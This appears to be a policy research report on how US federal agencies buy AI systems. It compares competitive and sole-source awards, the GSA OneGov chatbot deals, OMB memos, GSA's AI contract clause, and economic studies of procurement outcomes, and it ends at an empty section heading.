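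Negotiated contracts also work badly when the buyer can't judge quality. If the buyer can't tell whether the supplier's extra work was necessary, or whether an update made the system better or worse, a careless supplier can keep its good reputation. All five agencies told GAO that they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Officials working on the VA's Automated Decision Support system, which is meant to speed up veterans' benefits, said that limited expertise had made it hard to decide how to evaluate bids. An agency in that position would struggle both to run a good competition and to supervise a supplier it had chosen directly. With several bids, it could at least see where the companies disagreed.

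Trust also depends on the supplier believing that the agency might not hire it again. If changing suppliers has become too expensive for the agency, the supplier has less reason to cooperate, and negotiation loses one of its main advantages.

Besides running a price auction or making a private deal, federal agencies can hold a competition that considers quality and past performance, and then negotiate changes with the winner. OMB encourages agencies to describe their objectives instead of prescribing the work in detail, which lets companies compete even though the specification is incomplete. The economic theory is therefore a better argument against choosing the lowest fixed price than against competition in general.

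### When only one company can do the work

If only one company can meet an agency's needs, a competition delays the purchase without changing who gets the contract. The agency could instead spend that time negotiating for test results and audit access, which even a lone supplier has a financial reason to sell.

The usual contracting rules can also drive away companies that would do the work well. GAO notes that other transaction agreements may ease suppliers' concerns about intellectual property, slow awards and the special accounting systems that government contracts can require. An agency might use one to get a safer product from a company that would not enter an ordinary competition. But GAO has found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency, and OMB's guidance states that high-impact AI may need more transparency than usual.

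Agencies can struggle to tell whether only one company is capable of the work. The Labor Department dismissed its own call for capability statements as a formality, but a rival operator answered it. An AI company that has no equal today may soon have one. A senior GSA official compared the market to that of early search engines and warned agencies against committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista, which Google later overtook. A sole-source justification could be correct when an agency writes it and wrong a year later, so a short contract is safer than a long one.

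### How the OneGov agreements work

For general-purpose chatbots, GSA has made deals with several suppliers instead of choosing one. In April 2025 it launched OneGov, a program to negotiate software prices for the whole federal government. It announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that August, and one with xAI in September.

| Product | Introductory price | End of introductory terms | Replacement terms announced by late November 2026 |
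|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | September 30, 2026 | 50% off usage charges through 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 per agency for a year | October 31, 2026, after an extension | 40% off usage charges |
| Google's Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | February 28, 2027, after two extensions | None |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | March 2027 | None |
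| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | April 30, 2027 | None |

Most of the original prices come from FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025). The Perplexity terms come from GSA's web page *OneGov IT*, which also lists a free first year of Microsoft's Copilot and gives OpenAI's price as $1 per user, not per agency. An agency with 10,000 employees would then pay $10,000 instead of $1. Either amount is far less than the $1.8 million a year the same agency would pay under the $15 monthly license fee per user that OpenAI agreed to waive in its next deal.

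These agreements have features of both direct awards and competition. A company that meets GSA's criteria and can hold a contract in its supplier catalog may submit a promotional offer, and it does not have to beat a rival to be accepted. GSA nonetheless describes the process as competitive and based on the FAR. The companies were also aware of one another. Google went below the $1 price, and GSA advertised xAI's offer as the lowest yet. Rivalry may have pushed down the price even though the companies were not bidding for a single contract.

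GSA tells agencies that they must still follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes. But when the deals began, the FAR let agencies place an order below $10,000 with any supplier in the catalog without asking others for a quote. The deals were cheap enough that an agency could give its entire workforce a chatbot without having to compare suppliers.

Ask Sage, a company that helps organizations use AI products, filed protests with GAO against the first two agreements in August 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, argued that the agreements got around competition requirements and broke federal rules on security and commercial pricing.

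GSA's main reason for the deals was that agencies wanted to try the technology before beginning a long purchase. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of its purchasing arm, gave this explanation when GSA announced OpenAI's new agreement in September 2026. She has also argued that agencies lose bargaining power and end up with inconsistent terms when each negotiates separately. A central negotiator could, in principle, get audit or testing rights that a small agency could not get alone.

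Agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). GSA says the AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion and gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. That is about $400 in savings per employee. The announcement doesn't explain what GSA assumed agencies would otherwise have paid, and some agencies might have bought far fewer licenses at full price.

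The xAI agreement offers some evidence that a direct deal can include a safety check. Wired reported that an earlier deal had fallen through after Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts. A GSA official told FedScoop that the agency's AI safety team then tried to reproduce the problem in Grok 3 and Grok 4, looked for its cause and tested for systemic bias. GSA concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. This account comes from the agency that wanted the deal, and it includes no scores that an outsider could check. Still, GSA examined the model before signing, without pressure from a rival bidder.

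### Do low prices buy dependence?

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thinks the introductory prices hide the real cost. Employees build their work around a chatbot while it is nearly free, and the agency then finds it hard to give up when the price rises. Tillipman calls this behavioral lock-in, and it can happen even when the agency has no technical difficulty moving its data. She told a webinar that she would "weep" if she had to delete her own Claude account and the projects in it, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

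The FAR defines a related practice, "buying in", as offering a price below cost while expecting to raise it after the award or make up the loss on later contracts. Tillipman argues that agencies should secure their terms while the companies still want to win them as customers, because that bargaining power "will not survive renewal". This applies to safety terms as well as prices.

GSA denies that OneGov limits competition or creates lock-in, since agencies remain free to choose the product that suits them. The range of suppliers partly supports this. An agency unhappy with Gemini can order ChatGPT through the same catalog. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that GSA signed its first such contract in October 2026, with a Maryland software company. But the freedom to choose another product does not answer Tillipman's point about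 habits.

Agencies also had little information about what would happen after the promotion ended. In August 2026, a month before three of the largest deals were due to expire, GSA had not announced a plan for renewing them. According to a distributor's website, Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price. Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's office of IT products, acknowledged that prices would "eventually increase", but said some agencies had used the OneGov deals to negotiate their own contracts. Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) reports that even an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft asked for a public list of expiry dates and expected price increases.

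### What happened when the promotions ended

OpenAI's replacement agreement took effect on October 1, 2026, and runs until the end of 2028. Agencies pay half the usual rate for the tokens they use, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. There is no access fee or spending commitment (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic followed in late October with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase, while Google extended its $0.47 offer for a second time (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

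These terms partly answer the lock-in objection. An agency that owes no minimum can stop using ChatGPT without paying for licenses it no longer needs, and OpenAI's discount lasts 27 months. But a percentage discount does not cap an agency's spending, because the bill also depends on the usual rate and how much the agency uses. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner considers the costs hard to predict, partly because suppliers do not show clearly how they count and bill for tokens.

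The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the clearest test so far. It gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic made its $1 offer. On October 19, 2026, with the offer about to end, HHS announced plans to give Anthropic a sole-source award to keep the service running. HHS said in the notice that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis. Tillipman told FedScoop that these were fairly general chatbot services and that the notice looked like an admission of dependence (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026).

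HHS described the award as limited and temporary, and said it would later hold a competition for agreements with several suppliers. An interruption could disrupt employees' work, so a short extension is easier to defend than a long contract. The department's claim that no other product would do is harder to accept, because the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had already begun moving its own chatbot from Claude to Gemini. That move began earlier in 2026, after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government.

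## The case that contract terms and expert staff matter more than the award method

How far HHS can trust Claude under its planned sole-source award depends partly on what the contract lets the department do and whether its staff do it. The lack of rival bids may matter little if HHS has the right to run its own tests and move its data elsewhere, and employs people who can do both. An open competition could get HHS a good price but still leave it with no right to examine the product if it then signed the winner's standard terms of service.

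Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger of the University of California, Berkeley, made an early version of this argument in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). They pointed out that designing a machine-learning system involves policy decisions. For the disability-benefits tool, someone has to decide how many valid claims it may wrongly refuse for each invalid claim it catches. If officials set that ratio in a regulation, administrative law would generally require them to give reasons and invite public comment. When an agency buys the tool from a supplier, the supplier's engineers may have set the ratio, and officials may not know what it is.

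This can happen as easily after a competition as after a sole-source award. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to bring in technical experts, give reasons for important design choices, and use systems that let people see and challenge those choices. They made a legal argument and didn't measure whether systems bought in different ways were safer. They also called for more than a good contract, since an agency has to think about the ratio before it can write one into the terms.

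For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities. Some cities had begun to add AI reviews to their formal purchasing process, but cities also acquired AI in ways that bypassed that process, such as purchases too small to need a solicitation. Cities could then miss both the review and competition.

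A city could ask the maker of a cheap tool the same questions without inviting other bids, which suggests that the review matters more than the bidding. But the cities had often made the review part of the formal process, so purchases that skipped that process also skipped the review. Nineteen interviews can show that this happens, but not how often.

The effects of the award method and the contract terms are therefore hard to separate. Suppose a study found that AI systems were safer when the contract included audit rights, whether or not the agency had held a competition. Competition might still matter, because many of the agencies might have obtained those rights through it. A better test would examine terms that don't depend on the award method, such as those a government-wide rule requires in every contract.

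### What GAO found at four agencies

GAO's April 2026 review describes what happens when agencies buy AI without settled terms or enough experts. GAO chose 13 acquisitions to cover different kinds of AI, purchasing methods and effects on the public. For the Defense Department, it picked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It read 44 contracts and agreements dated from September 2018 to February 2025.

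GAO also interviewed officials at those four agencies and the Commerce Department. It took the problems that most of the five had raised, grouped them into six areas, and confirmed that all five agencies faced each one:

- getting access to technical experts;
- protecting government data and intellectual property rights;
- fitting AI into traditional purchasing timelines and contract approaches;
- defining requirements and contract terms;
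- testing before the award and continuously afterwards;
- understanding AI prices and total costs.

Skipping competition might help with timelines, and holding a competition might help with prices. The other four problems concern what the agency asks for and which staff are available to ask for it, so changing the award method would not solve them directly.

Officials said experts were critical for defining requirements and judging proposals, and useful after the award for measuring how well the system worked. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, officials buying a tool that detects unusual network activity had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts, and this delayed their work on the purchase.

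An agency can't make up for the shortage by requiring the supplier to pass a standard test. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist because AI services vary so much. So someone has to design a test for each use.

Judging prices takes expertise too. The Army received proposals to license AI for a new infantry combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. Officials rejected them and began looking for cheaper licensing models. GAO doesn't report whether the Army had another supplier ready, so it's unclear whether competition gave officials the confidence to refuse.

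Agencies could make up for some of the shortage by learning from each other, but none of the four whose purchases GAO examined required staff to record lessons systematically. Officials said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and wanted contract terms that other agencies had vetted. Some had learned from their own mistakes, such as those running the military's Maven image-analysis program, whose early contracts lacked AI-related requirements. OMB had told GSA to build an online repository for sharing such lessons, but the agencies were not prepared to contribute. GAO recommended that all four require officials to collect and submit lessons, and they agreed.

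GAO did not compare competed with uncompeted awards. Its findings fit the view that terms and staff matter more, but they would also fit if competed contracts had better terms. The newest contract GAO read predates OMB's purchasing memo by two months, so the review can't show whether the memo has improved anything.

### What OMB's memo requires of a sole-source award

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from OMB's director known as M-25-22, sets out the main federal rules for AI contracts. One of its aims is a competitive AI market, but it has no separate rules for sole-source awards, so whether a provision applies to a sole-source award depends on that provision's wording.

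| Provision | How strong it is | Does it bind a sole-source award? |
|---|---|---|
| Test proposed systems before the award | Agencies must, "to the greatest extent practicable" | Probably, if the supplier submits a proposal |
| Monitor the system regularly | The contract must make this possible | Yes |
| Hide test data from the supplier | Agencies should | Yes, if the agency runs an independent evaluation |
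| Disclose the supplier's test methods | The contract must describe them | Yes |
| Make data and models portable | The contract must address lock-in, but the protections can vary | Yes |
| Arrange access to data at closeout | Agencies should | Yes, but only as far as the contract provides |

The testing rule is better read as requiring an agency to test the product even when it is considering only one proposal. The rule applies "when evaluating proposals", which could suggest a competition, but a lone supplier often submits a proposal too, and the agency has to evaluate it at least far enough to decide whether the price is fair. The rule also covers "any offered AI system or service", which can describe a single offer.

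Some purchases involve no proposal. An agency might order a license at a catalog price, or receive AI as an extra feature of something it already wanted. GSA got a customer-service chatbot when a company included one in software for tracking building maintenance. The memo is less strict about AI features added to a product already under contract, recommending that agencies consider requiring suppliers to notify them first.

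The phrase "to the greatest extent practicable" leaves a wider gap, because an agency with a tight deadline or no suitable data could decide that testing was impracticable, and the memo does not require it to record why or get anyone's approval. By contrast, an agency that skips competition usually has to write a justification and have an official sign it. The phrase has already caused some confusion about the rule's strength. GAO's summary table lists pre-award testing as something OMB encourages, although Vought wrote "must".

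Agencies can test earlier, during market research, before they commit to a supplier. Where practicable, they should seek demonstrations and tests under conditions close to those in which they plan to use the system. An agency could try three products at this stage and find out whether only one meets its needs.

The rules for the period after the award are easier to apply. They cover "contracts for AI systems and services" regardless of how the agency chose the supplier, although the memo qualifies them with "where applicable". The contract must let the agency evaluate the system's performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. The agency must also monitor the system itself.

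An agency that runs an independent evaluation must choose the test data. The data should resemble what the system handles in use, and the supplier should have no access to it. If the maker of the benefits tool trained it on the agency's test claims, the tool might get 98% of those claims right but only 91% of new ones. The agency would discover the 7-point difference only by testing the tool on claims the supplier had never seen.

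Under the memo, the supplier must give the agency the access and time it needs for the evaluation, but the agency may let the supplier do the testing instead. The agency must then watch the testing closely and demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. An agency with no data scientists is the most likely to choose supplier testing, even though it is the least able to check the results.

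Contracts must also describe how the supplier examines, tests and validates its system. They must not stop the agency from disclosing the methods or results internally, but a supplier could still insist that the agency keep them from the public. For other documentation, the memo mostly encourages agencies to get what they need to understand the system and track its performance. For high-impact AI, however, agencies must tell suppliers what documentation they will have to provide.

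Vought lists several possible protections against lock-in. The supplier could train agency staff to run the system, make data and models easy to move, or give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract. A footnote suggests also judging bidders on other criteria, including open-source licenses and the absence of minimum spending requirements, but an agency with only one supplier has no other bidders to compare.

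The closeout rule takes effect once an agency decides not to extend a contract. The agency should then work with the supplier to carry out any contract terms on continued access to data, agree on a usable format and plan any transfer. This helps only if the agency negotiated good terms at the start.

### Purchases the memo misses

The memo applies to contracts from solicitations that agencies issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after its publication. The first OneGov deals and the Defense Department's four agreements with leading AI companies came before then. The memo also applies to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew or extend them, so a sole-source contract from 2023 may not stay exempt.

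Read literally, the OMB memo's start date doesn't cover some sole-source awards, because it depends on when the solicitation was issued, and a company can win a contract with an unsolicited research proposal. OMB probably didn't intend to exempt such contracts, and the memo already excludes AI for basic, applied or experimental research unless the research aims to develop a particular application for the agency. The memo's coverage of other transaction agreements is also uncertain. It applies broadly to AI that agencies acquire, but it places most of its binding terms in "contracts", and these agreements are not procurement contracts.

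The exclusion of national security systems is much larger. Federal law defines these as systems involved in intelligence, military command, weapons and other military missions, but not routine administration such as payroll. The memo could therefore cover a chatbot that helps Pentagon staff with office work, but not AI that selects targets. Vought also exempted the intelligence agencies entirely. Since the Defense Department accounts for nearly all the potential value of federal AI contracts, most of that value may fall outside the memo.

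It also excludes common commercial products that contain AI. An agency has to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI would not. As office software gains more AI features, a product could lose its exemption without the agency buying anything new.

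OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-22, and GAO treated it as current in April 2026. In December 2025, OMB added requirements for language models in a separate memo, M-26-04. Agencies buying a language model must ask for the supplier's acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar technical summary, guidance for users, and a way for users to give feedback. These requirements also apply whether or not the agency held a competition.

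### Rules that follow the use of the system

Vought's purchasing memo also requires contracts for high-impact AI to comply with a companion memo, M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI. Before deploying the benefits tool, the agency must test it under realistic conditions. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, data quality and possible effects on people's rights. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the tool must examine that assessment.

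Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it and keep appropriate human oversight. People whose claims it affects must be able to seek review or appeal where appropriate, and the agency should consider feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

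An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system by finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. If the agency can't see the supplier's code, model or training data, it must still test the system another way, for instance by submitting claims to it and checking its answers.

M-25-21 supports the contract-terms view more strongly than the purchasing memo does, because it applies to a system however the agency acquired it. If the use is high-impact, the same rules apply whether the system came through a free trial, a task order or a competed contract. The weakness is that the agency classifies its own systems and grants its own waivers. An agency that depends on one supplier may be reluctant to conclude that it has to switch the system off.

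### GSA's standard clause

OMB's memo specifies which subjects a contract must address but leaves much of the wording to agencies. GSA has tried to supply that wording in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of clause 552.239-7001. Contracting officers would have had to insert the clause in every solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". GSA released the draft on March 6, 2026, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

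The draft let the government run automated tests on a system at any time, using its own benchmarks, which it could keep secret. The contractor would have to provide the tools for testing and, on request, existing documents on the system's decision-making, known biases, limitations and performance. It would also have to let agencies export their data in a form that another system could read and reconstruct.

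Another term required the contractor to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a new version of the model alongside the old one before withdrawing the old one, for 30 days if the update was major or 15 days if it was minor. This could give the benefits agency enough time to run its test claims through both versions and compare the errors.

But the draft also prohibited an AI system from refusing to answer because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", which could have overridden the supplier's own safety restrictions. Because the clause was mandatory, any mistakes in it would have applied to as many AI contracts as its protections.

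GSA removed that term in the version it published on June 17, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The new draft applied only when a large language model processed government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products and models that were incidental to the purchase. It also replaced a ban on foreign AI with a requirement to maximize the use of American models.

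The narrower scope leaves out many systems that could harm people. If the benefits tool scored claims with an older kind of machine learning instead of a language model, OMB's memo would cover it but GSA's clause would not. Contractors also gained protections. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets in the documentation rules and a right to written notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA could terminate a contract for cause.

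Industry still objected. GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, urged GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that GSA had no authority to impose a government-wide rule and that a platform company should not have to answer for models it doesn't control. Nvidia argued that the publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never see the government's data and so could not carry out duties to protect it.

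The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but warned that compliance costs could fall hardest on small businesses. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), another trade group, had argued in its comments on the first draft that excessive requirements could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies "less, not more, secure".

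These groups have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the point about control is serious. A reseller can promise an agency the right to test a model, but only the company running the model can provide access. Unless the reseller gets the same promise from that company, the agency can enforce its right only against a reseller that cannot provide the access.

GSA issued the final version of the clause in late September 2026 as a deviation from its own purchasing rules. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, not when a contractor uses AI internally. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes outputs less accurate. The government may run automated tests for safety, truthfulness and bias, and may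 suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed the problem.

The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents and document tools in which a language model is "a material feature". It also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This stops a contractor from using its standard terms to take back what it granted in the contract.

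Some critics of the earlier drafts were relieved, mainly because GSA had removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". Tillipman responded, "Hallelujah". But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). An agency could use the same testing power to find dangerous errors or to pressure a company over its politics.

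The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its catalog contracts in an update scheduled for November 6. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is due to follow, but GSA had not announced dates when it issued the deviation.

The law firm Alston & Bird notes that GSA designed the clause for its government-wide contracts. An order under one of these contracts should carry the same testing rights whether the agency compared three suppliers or considered only one. A department that signs its own contract with an AI company doesn't have to follow GSA's regulation, although it could copy the clause.

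### Can a lone supplier refuse?

One objection is that good terms don't help if the only supplier won't accept them. An agency that needs the product may give way, even if it knows exactly what to ask for. Supporters of mandatory clauses reply that a contracting officer can't give away a term they have no power to remove, and that a supplier that knows this has less reason to hold out.

Suppose a company expects to earn $4 million from a contract, and complying with a testing clause would cost it $1 million. If the clause is negotiable, the company can delay signing in the hope that the agency drops it. If the clause is mandatory, the company has good reason to sign, because it would still earn $3 million and would earn nothing by refusing. But if the contract would earn only $600,000 before testing, the company would lose $400,000 by signing, and it would refuse unless the agency paid at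 least that much more.

A mandatory clause works best when the government's business is valuable to the supplier. The clause doesn't set the price, so a supplier with no rivals could still charge extra for accepting it. Paying extra would be better for safety than signing without any right to test.

One company has already risked losing federal business over a contract term. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes how the Defense Department insisted that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The dispute led to the government-wide ban on the company's products. Because the dispute was about how the government could use the model, it doesn't show that a company would give up as much to avoid tests or audits, which are less of a burden and don't require it to support uses it opposes.

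Companies can also try to avoid the clause by selling to the government outside GSA's contracts, as some warned GSA they might have to do. Other transaction agreements would let them negotiate terms from scratch. GSA could also approve an exception for an important supplier. If agencies respond to refusals in these ways, the clause will be mandatory mainly for companies that the government could easily replace.

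Companies did some of their bargaining earlier, over the clause itself rather than over each contract. GSA gave them much of what they wanted, including a limit on their liability for the cost of shutting down a system. But GSA kept the government's right to run its own tests from the first draft through the final version. Companies apparently could not get that right removed collectively, and a sole supplier may find it even harder to get it removed from one contract.

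The first draft of the clause protected some parts of safety assurance better than others. It let the agency and supplier revise the terms on portability and model changes in an individual order, but not those on testing and documentation. A lone supplier could have accepted government tests and still bargained for weaker exit terms, so the agency could have found a serious problem and been unable to leave the supplier.

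Even when suppliers can't refuse a right, an agency needs staff who can exercise it. GSA staff already run performance tests on leading models for USAi, GSA's platform that gives federal employees access to several chatbots. An agency without its own data scientists could use those results, but they wouldn't show how often a model wrongly denies a disability claim.

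## Whether contracts awarded without competition turn out worse

If competition protects the public, contracts awarded without it should go wrong more often. Economists have tested versions of this prediction on government purchases of buildings, services, supplies and information technology, using delays, cost overruns and officials' ratings as measures. No published study appears to compare the safety of AI systems bought with and without competition, so the evidence has to come from other purchases and from the history of large government IT projects.

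### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing how often competitive and sole-source contracts run into problems can't by itself show whether skipping competition makes contracts turn out worse. Agencies are more likely to skip competition when a job is urgent or so specialized that few companies can do it, and such jobs would be risky however the agency chose the supplier.

Suppose that simple contracts get into serious trouble 10% of the time and hard ones 40% of the time, whether or not the agency holds a competition. If the agency mostly competes the simple ones, the totals look like this:

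| | Simple contracts | Hard contracts | Contracts in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competitive contracts | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| 100 sole-source contracts | 30 | 70 | 31 |

The sole-source contracts fail almost twice as often as the competed ones, even though the award method does not affect whether a contract fails. The bias can also make sole-source buying look better than it is, if an agency skips competition only when extending routine contracts with suppliers that are doing well.

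Federal data contain an example of this problem. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) ranked agencies by how highly employees rated the work of their own units. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranked highest, and the VA and the Justice Department lowest. Yet the VA and Justice had better records on both delays and cost overruns, probably because NASA buys things that are much harder to deliver.

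Better studies look for a rule or an accident that changes how an agency buys without changing what it buys.

### What happens when more companies can bid

Since 2001, federal rules have generally required agencies to advertise planned contracts above $25,000 on a government website. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, used this rule to study the effects of advertising. They examined roughly 86,000 contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000 that the Army, Navy and Air Force awarded in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. A $24,000 purchase is probably much like a $26,000 one, so if results jump at $25,000, advertising is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

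Offices could choose to advertise contracts below the threshold, and some contracts above it were exempt, so the share on the website rose only from about 30% just below the threshold to 50% just above it. The average number of offers rose by about 0.4. If that whole increase came from the extra 20 contracts in every 100 that appeared online, each drew about two more offers, a large increase given that the average contract received 3.5.

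Advertising lowered the initial price by about 6%, or $1,456 on a contract at the threshold. But among companies that had won enough contracts for a comparison, advertising made a contract 7.6 percentage points more likely to go over budget and 5.0 points more likely to finish late.

Advertised contracts might have gone worse because companies bid too low or because the advertisements attracted worse companies. To separate these explanations, Carril and colleagues compared each company's advertised contracts with its own unadvertised ones. The increase in overruns shrank to 2.2 points and the increase in delays disappeared, and neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from which companies advertising led offices to choose. Offices that advertised had to consider unfamiliar companies, which were typically farther away and more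 prone to overruns, rather than just inviting companies they trusted.

Advertising a contract clearly increased overruns and delays only in the most complex quarter of product categories, which included customized services such as running a facility. It had little visible downside for simple goods such as fuel and lumber. Carril and colleagues estimated that the military could save about $104 million a year by advertising nearly all of its simplest purchases and few of its complex ones.

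These findings are the best evidence for defenders of direct awards, who argue that competition suits simple purchases better than complex ones. An AI tool for deciding disability claims would surely count as complex. Software and computer equipment were also among the most common purchases in the sample, so the findings cover more than goods such as lumber.

But every contract in the sample was competitive. The comparison is between competitions that an office advertised widely and those it advertised less, or only to companies it knew. Even the quarter of contracts that drew a single offer were not sole-source awards, because the bidder didn't know it had no rivals.

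How the military chose winners also limits how far the finding applies. For contracts this small, officers almost always took the lowest price that met the specifications, and they were not required to collect or use formal records of past performance. An agency buying an AI system for millions of dollars can reject a low bidder with a poor record. This should prevent some of the harm, although it won't help much if the agency can't judge whether a bidder's AI is any good.

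The study also doesn't show what would happen if officials could decide for themselves when to advertise. They might use that freedom to keep out weak companies or to favor friends. In a simulation, letting officials choose produced lower costs than advertising everything or nothing, but only for purchases of medium complexity. Some officials also seem to have avoided the existing rule by keeping purchases just under $25,000. The number of unadvertised contracts just below that amount was about 12% higher than the researchers would otherwise expect, but correcting for this changed the other results only modestly.

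### What Italian officials did with more freedom

*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared Italian public works projects worth more than €300,000 with those worth less. Above that value, the law nearly always required an auction open to every certified company. Below it, officials could more easily hold a restricted auction, in which they chose whom to invite.

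The researchers used public works that Italian authorities auctioned between 2000 and 2005. Road projects clustered suspiciously just below the threshold, perhaps because an official can split a road into two contracts more easily than a building, so they dropped roads and concentrated on building construction.

Officials with more freedom were significantly more likely to give a company repeat work. This could be a sign of corruption or of officials rewarding good builders, but the other results fit the second explanation better. The three economists reported in a VoxEU column that the extra freedom had no effect in their main sample on the number of bidders, the size of the winning discount or cost overruns. They found some evidence of longer delays, but it didn't hold up under different methods. Among projects closest to the threshold, total building time fell.

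The economists also compared similar contractors and found that they delivered faster if they had already won a contract from the same authority. The pattern was strongest below €300,000, where officials had the most freedom. This would make sense if officials remembered who did good work. However, comparing similar contractors gives weaker evidence than comparing projects at a legal threshold, because the researchers might have missed a difference between the companies.

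The Italian study is seriously limited as evidence about sole-source awards, however, because even the more discretionary procedure required an authority to invite at least 15 bidders, as Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2013) noted in an early draft. An American agency would regard inviting 15 AI companies to bid as vigorous competition. The result suggests that officials can safely exclude some companies, but it doesn't show that they can safely consider only one.

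The economists also warned that the result might not carry over to countries with looser rules than Italy's. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues later found, in *Procurement with Manipulation*, that many authorities run by appointed officials had adjusted contract values to stay just below such thresholds, while those run by elected officials had not. This is another reason for caution, because officials who deliberately avoid a rule may use their freedom differently from officials whose contracts happen to fall below the threshold.

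### How much the purchasing office matters

The American and Italian results both depend on officials knowing which companies are good. Decarolis and colleagues measured more directly how much the officials matter by linking federal contracts for services and construction to an annual survey of federal employees, covering 96 bureaus in 23 agencies from 2010 to 2015. They measured a bureau's competence mainly by how employees rated the overall quality of their unit's work.

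Comparing strong and weak bureaus directly would run into the NASA problem, because strong bureaus take on harder contracts. The researchers needed something that changed a bureau's competence without changing what it bought, so they used the deaths of relatively young, highly paid managers and other white-collar staff. These deaths aren't timed around contracts, and losing a key person disrupts an office, especially one that was already poorly run. The researchers could then see whether contracts went worse in bureaus that lost competence this way.

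Bureaus that were one standard deviation more competent, a fairly large but realistic difference, had 23% fewer days of delay, 29% smaller cost overruns, and about half as many contract renegotiations. If every bureau were as competent as one NASA research center that ranked in the top tenth, the government would avoid an estimated $2.6 billion in overruns each year.

The researchers then looked at what made a bureau competent. Evidence they considered only suggestive pointed to cooperation among its employees more than to incentives or individual skill. This makes sense for AI, where a contracting officer may know the law, a data scientist may know how to test a model, and a caseworker may know which errors hurt people. Certifying the contracting officer wouldn't involve the other two in the purchase.

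These findings support the view that staff matter more than the award method, but the study estimates only how competence affects contracts in general. It doesn't test whether a competent office gets better results from a sole-source award than a less competent one gets from a competition. The measure of competence is also rough, because employees graded their own units and a bureau can employ hundreds of people who have nothing to do with purchasing. The estimate is right only if a death affected contracts solely by making the bureau less competent. If the death also delayed decisions in some other way, the estimate would be too large.

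### Rushed IT projects

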